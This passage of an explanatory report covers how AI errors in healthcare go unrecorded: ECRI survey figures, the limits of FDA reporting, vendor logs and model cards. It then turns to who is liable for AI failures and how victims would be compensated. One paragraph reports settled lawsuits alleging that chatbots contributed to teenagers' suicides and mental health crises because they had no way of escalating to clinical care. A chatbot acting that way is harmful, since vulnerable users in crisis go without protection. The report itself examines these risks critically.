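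ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for safety, quality or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures do not show how often AI is wrong, because a respondent who saw one error in 100,000 outputs counts the same as one who saw 50. The 35% who were unsure are more revealing, since many of these people are in charge of finding such errors.

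Reports to the FDA are compulsory but narrower. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, along with malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. These duties don't cover software that isn't regulated as a device, so bad advice that an LLM gives a doctor may not appear in the FDA's records. ECRI's network accepts reports of such cases, but reporting is voluntary.

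Neither system can record an error that nobody recognises, and neither counts the patients the AI treated without harm, so they cannot provide a failure rate. In the earlier example, a faulty update severely harmed 4,110 people. If doctors suspected the AI in one case in 20 and reported one in ten of those, the update would produce about 20 reports. If each report came from a different hospital and omitted the model version, investigators could easily mistake them for unrelated errors.

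ECRI warns in an article by TechTarget (2026) that staff may also not report problems because they fear blame or find the forms too complicated. Automatic logs would help with both problems, because a vendor could count every referral, override and version change without waiting for a complaint. But the vendor would then hold the evidence against its own product, so an outside body would need access to the logs. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* finds that most American hospitals lack the infrastructure to oversee AI responsibly, so they could not easily do this work themselves.

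An American rule from 2024 requires AI in certified health-record software to have a "model card", which people have compared to a nutrition label. The health department has proposed weakening the requirement, according to Digital Health Insights. A card could help a hospital judge whether the developer had tested the AI on patients like its own, though it could not reveal a new failure.

### Who is liable

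When a clinician approves an AI's wrong answer, a patient can sue the clinician or the hospital under ordinary malpractice law. Without that approval, the clinic that used the AI, the company that sold it, or the provider of the underlying model could be responsible.

A contract can settle part of the liability question in advance. The maker of IDx-DR assumes liability for its system, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. This arrangement is easier to accept for a device used for one question about the retina than for an LLM used for any question about health. Bressman and colleagues propose holding the supervising clinician and hospital liable for restricted or higher-risk uses, and making developers liable as autonomy increases. The AMA's October framework instead divides responsibility according to who had authority and control, knew about the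 risk and could have prevented the harm.

Both approaches seem reasonable for a hallucination in an autonomous service, where the developer had the most control. They are harder to apply to an outage. If a patient has a stroke while the AI is offline, the clinic may have had no fallback, and the vendor may have relied on a single cloud company whose contract may exclude such losses. After a cyberattack, the vendor could blame the hospital for failing to install a patch, and the hospital could blame the vendor for supplying vulnerable software.

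American courts have had little opportunity to settle these questions. In January 2026, families settled five lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and severe mental health crises. The families alleged that the systems had no clinical escalation protocol for minors who expressed an intention to harm themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). The settlements do not establish whether the law required such a protocol. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Patients will have to show that an AI was defective and caused their injury, but not that its maker was careless.

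Victims of a shared failure may go uncompensated even when liability is clear. The earlier figures for American malpractice work out at about $235,000 per lawsuit, so paying that amount to each of the 4,110 people harmed by the faulty update would cost about $970 million. A large technology company could pay that, but a start-up probably could not, and its insurer would face all the claims at once. A licensing office could require enough insurance to cover such an event, which would also give insurers a reason to check whether the fallback works.
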